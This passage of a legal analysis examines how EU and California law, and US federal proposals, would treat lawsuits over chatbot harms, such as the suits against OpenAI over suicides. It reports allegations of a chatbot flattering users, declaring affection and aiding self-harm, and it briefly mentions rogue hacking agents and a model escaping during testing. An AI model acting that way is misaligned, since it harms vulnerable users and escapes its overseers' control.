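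Once the parents had established a defect, the court would presume that it caused the damage if the damage was of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect. Under the recitals, judges should decide this mainly by looking at similar cases. That would work well for a battery that catches fire, but researchers have not established a pattern linking chatbots to suicide, so OpenAI would dispute that the damage was "typically" consistent with the defect.

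The presumption most relevant to AI applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals mention a claimant who would otherwise have to "explain the inner workings of an AI system". In Europe, this partly answers Ganesh's question about the missing line of code, because the parents could win without identifying the faulty line or number in the model.

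The presumption is less generous than it may seem to an American reader, because German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, a stricter standard than California's "more likely than not". If "likely" means a probability above 50%, the directive mostly gives German families the standard of proof the Raines already have. The plaintiff in the earlier invented example, who had a 45% chance of being saved by a safer design, would then still lose. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that makes the "excessive difficulties" condition easier to meet, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

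### OpenAI's defences and what a family could win

OpenAI could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany keeps this defence, but Finland does not plan to offer it. In a claim over sycophancy, the defence would be as weak as the similar defence to a failure-to-warn claim in California. It would also fail if the defect became discoverable while OpenAI still controlled the product, and the recitals treat a company as keeping control for as long as it can supply updates.

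For the same reason, OpenAI could not avoid liability by showing that a model was safe at release if a later update made it dangerous. It could also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the model safe.

A court could reduce OpenAI's liability if the user was at fault, but not because someone else also contributed to the harm. This would matter most in a case like Suzanne Adams's. If a defect in ChatGPT had helped cause her killing, OpenAI could not reduce what it owed her family by blaming her son, although it could in California.

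OpenAI could not use the two American federal defences, Section 230 and the First Amendment, in a German court. But a German family would win far less money. The directive leaves compensation for grief to national law, and German courts typically award a close relative roughly €10,000. A California lawsuit is harder to win but could still be a much larger threat to a company of OpenAI's size.

### Which countries are ready

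Each country has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect, a process called transposition, so the Berlin family's rights would come from German law. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had prepared drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, three weeks after consultation on a draft ended (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, but with a start date of 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag 2026,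 *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). That is about three weeks after the EU's deadline.

If a country misses the deadline, a family there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company such as OpenAI. Judges must interpret the country's existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. For a while, whether ChatGPT is a product may therefore depend on which country the user lived in.

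### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's legislature has passed two relevant laws, AB 316 and SB 243, but they address narrower questions and neither classifies chatbots as products. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without this law, OpenAI might have argued that GPT-4o's reply was an independent act that broke the chain of causation between the company's choices and the injury. K&L Gates describes the law as part of a trend towards deciding causation on the facts rather than accepting "AI did it" as a complete excuse.

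Under AB 316, a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault. This leaves OpenAI its main arguments, because none of those reported from its answer to the Raines requires claiming that ChatGPT acted on its own. The law also doesn't help plaintiffs prove that a model's design is defective.

### California's law on companion chatbots

SB 243 imposes direct duties on companies that offer companion chatbots, defined as systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services, and must publish details of that protocol. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not one.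 If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and damages of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. They do not have to show that the chatbot is a product or that its design is defective, so their suits avoid several of the disputes in the San Francisco cases.

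OpenAI may dispute that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot. The law excludes bots that serve only certain purposes, such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT does much more than that, and the plaintiffs' allegations about its memory, warmth and declarations of affection closely match the definition. Deciding what counts as a violation is harder. A company clearly breaks the law if it has no protocol, but it may not if a reasonable protocol fails in one conversation. A family would also have to prove that the violation caused the injury, so the problems with causation would remain.

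SB 243 could still strengthen a negligence claim, because California courts can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. K&L Gates also expects plaintiffs to cite such laws where they do not directly apply, as evidence of which risks companies could foresee and which safeguards were reasonable.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. He worried that such broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using these tools. A jury would face the same difficulty in weighing the risks of a safer design against its costs, but the governor had to consider every chatbot at once.

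### Conduct in 2024 and 2025

The two California laws came too late for most of the San Francisco cases, including those over the deaths of Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and Suzanne Adams in 2025. California courts presume that a new law does not change the consequences of earlier conduct unless the legislature clearly intended it to.

The leading case on this is *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), in which a student was injured while trying to make fireworks from chemicals he had bought. After his injury but before his trial, voters adopted a rule that each defendant pays only its own share of losses such as grief. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the rule to his injury. Courts will probably also refuse to apply SB 243 if the San Francisco families claim damages under it for events in 2025.

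The Raines have a slightly better argument for applying AB 316, because courts can apply a new rule of trial procedure to a trial about old events. They could say that the law only controls which arguments a defendant may make in court. OpenAI would answer that removing a defence changes its liability for what it did in 2024. The dispute may never matter much, since OpenAI has better defences than claiming that ChatGPT caused the harm autonomously.

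The laws might even help OpenAI slightly in the older cases. OpenAI could argue to Schulman that legislators would not have needed to require suicide protocols in 2025 if companies had already owed users that duty. The families can reply that legislators often put into statute duties that courts already recognize, and that OpenAI had its own rules on self-harm long before the law required any.

Mathias Habib died in April 2026, after both laws took effect, so his family's case does not have the same timing problem. But Mathias was from Lebanon, and SB 243 defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. Schulman might read the law as protecting only users in the state, even though OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

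### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could settle whether AI systems are products for the whole United States, which no California court can do. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed one in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let injured people bring federal claims against developers, including for defective design and failure to warn.

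The bill would defeat OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, but jurors would still face much the same questions about design and causation. It could not remove the First Amendment defence, because Congress cannot override the Constitution with an ordinary law. K&L Gates still described the bill as a proposal in March 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, another senator will have to reintroduce it because Durbin is retiring.

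In September 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by AI agents. A law aimed at rogue agents might not help someone like Irwin, whose complaint is that a chatbot praised his physics. It would also have to treat users differently, since a person who directs a hacking agent could be a defendant, while Irwin is a plaintiff.

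### Efforts to override state law

Other proposals in Washington could take away legal claims that people can bring now. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a national law that would override many of them, but not state child-safety protections. The order concerned state regulation of AI, and a president cannot abolish state tort law by executive order. Lena Kempe argued in Bloomberg Government that it therefore gave companies no "get-out-of-jail-free card".

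Congress can override state tort law, and how many claims survived would depend on the wording it chose. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, with an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. The exception would probably have covered ordinary negligence and strict liability, but it might not have covered AB 316 and SB 243, because they single out AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

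A future federal law without such an exception could block tort claims. Charles Riegel sued the maker of a balloon catheter that had burst during a procedure on his heart. A federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" to those for certain approved medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the duties in an ordinary tort claim are requirements too, so his claims failed. If Congress barred state "requirements" for AI models in similar language, OpenAI would cite *Riegel* to seek dismissal of claims like the Raines'. The families would face less risk if Congress expressly preserved tort claims or created a federal claim in their place.

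### Whether to leave the matter to courts

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should usually let people try new technologies and deal with harm afterwards, partly through the common law, the rules judges develop case by case. On this view, a court can examine what happened to Adam Raine, whereas a legislature has to guess which chatbots will hurt people and how. A general rule about defective products can also outlast any legal definition of a chatbot.

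Durbin argued that the AI LEAD Act would lead companies to design safer systems by letting victims sue them. He and Thierer therefore disagree less about whether courts should punish harm than about whether Congress has to act first. Under Durbin's approach, families would not each have to prove that a chatbot is a product, and OpenAI could not keep that question unanswered by settling the strongest cases.

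European politicians are similarly divided over whether the new directive is enough. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" at a debate in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which she said people call "cheap, dangerous junk", not innovation. She wants a new law that also covers testing and development.

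Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation. That is a reasonable objection to more safety rules, but it doesn't address compensation, because the AI Act doesn't give an injured person a right to damages. The product liability directive does, but it doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, and it may not cover a model that escapes during a test before reaching the market. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses such gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist who also wants new liability rules.

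Van Sparrentak's comparison to an exploding charger fits a chatbot that gives a teenager practical help with self-harm better than one that flatters an adult. A charger plainly should not explode, and the European directive would let a court presume that one that did was defective. But people disagree about how firmly a chatbot should contradict its users, and no legislature has yet told judges how to decide.
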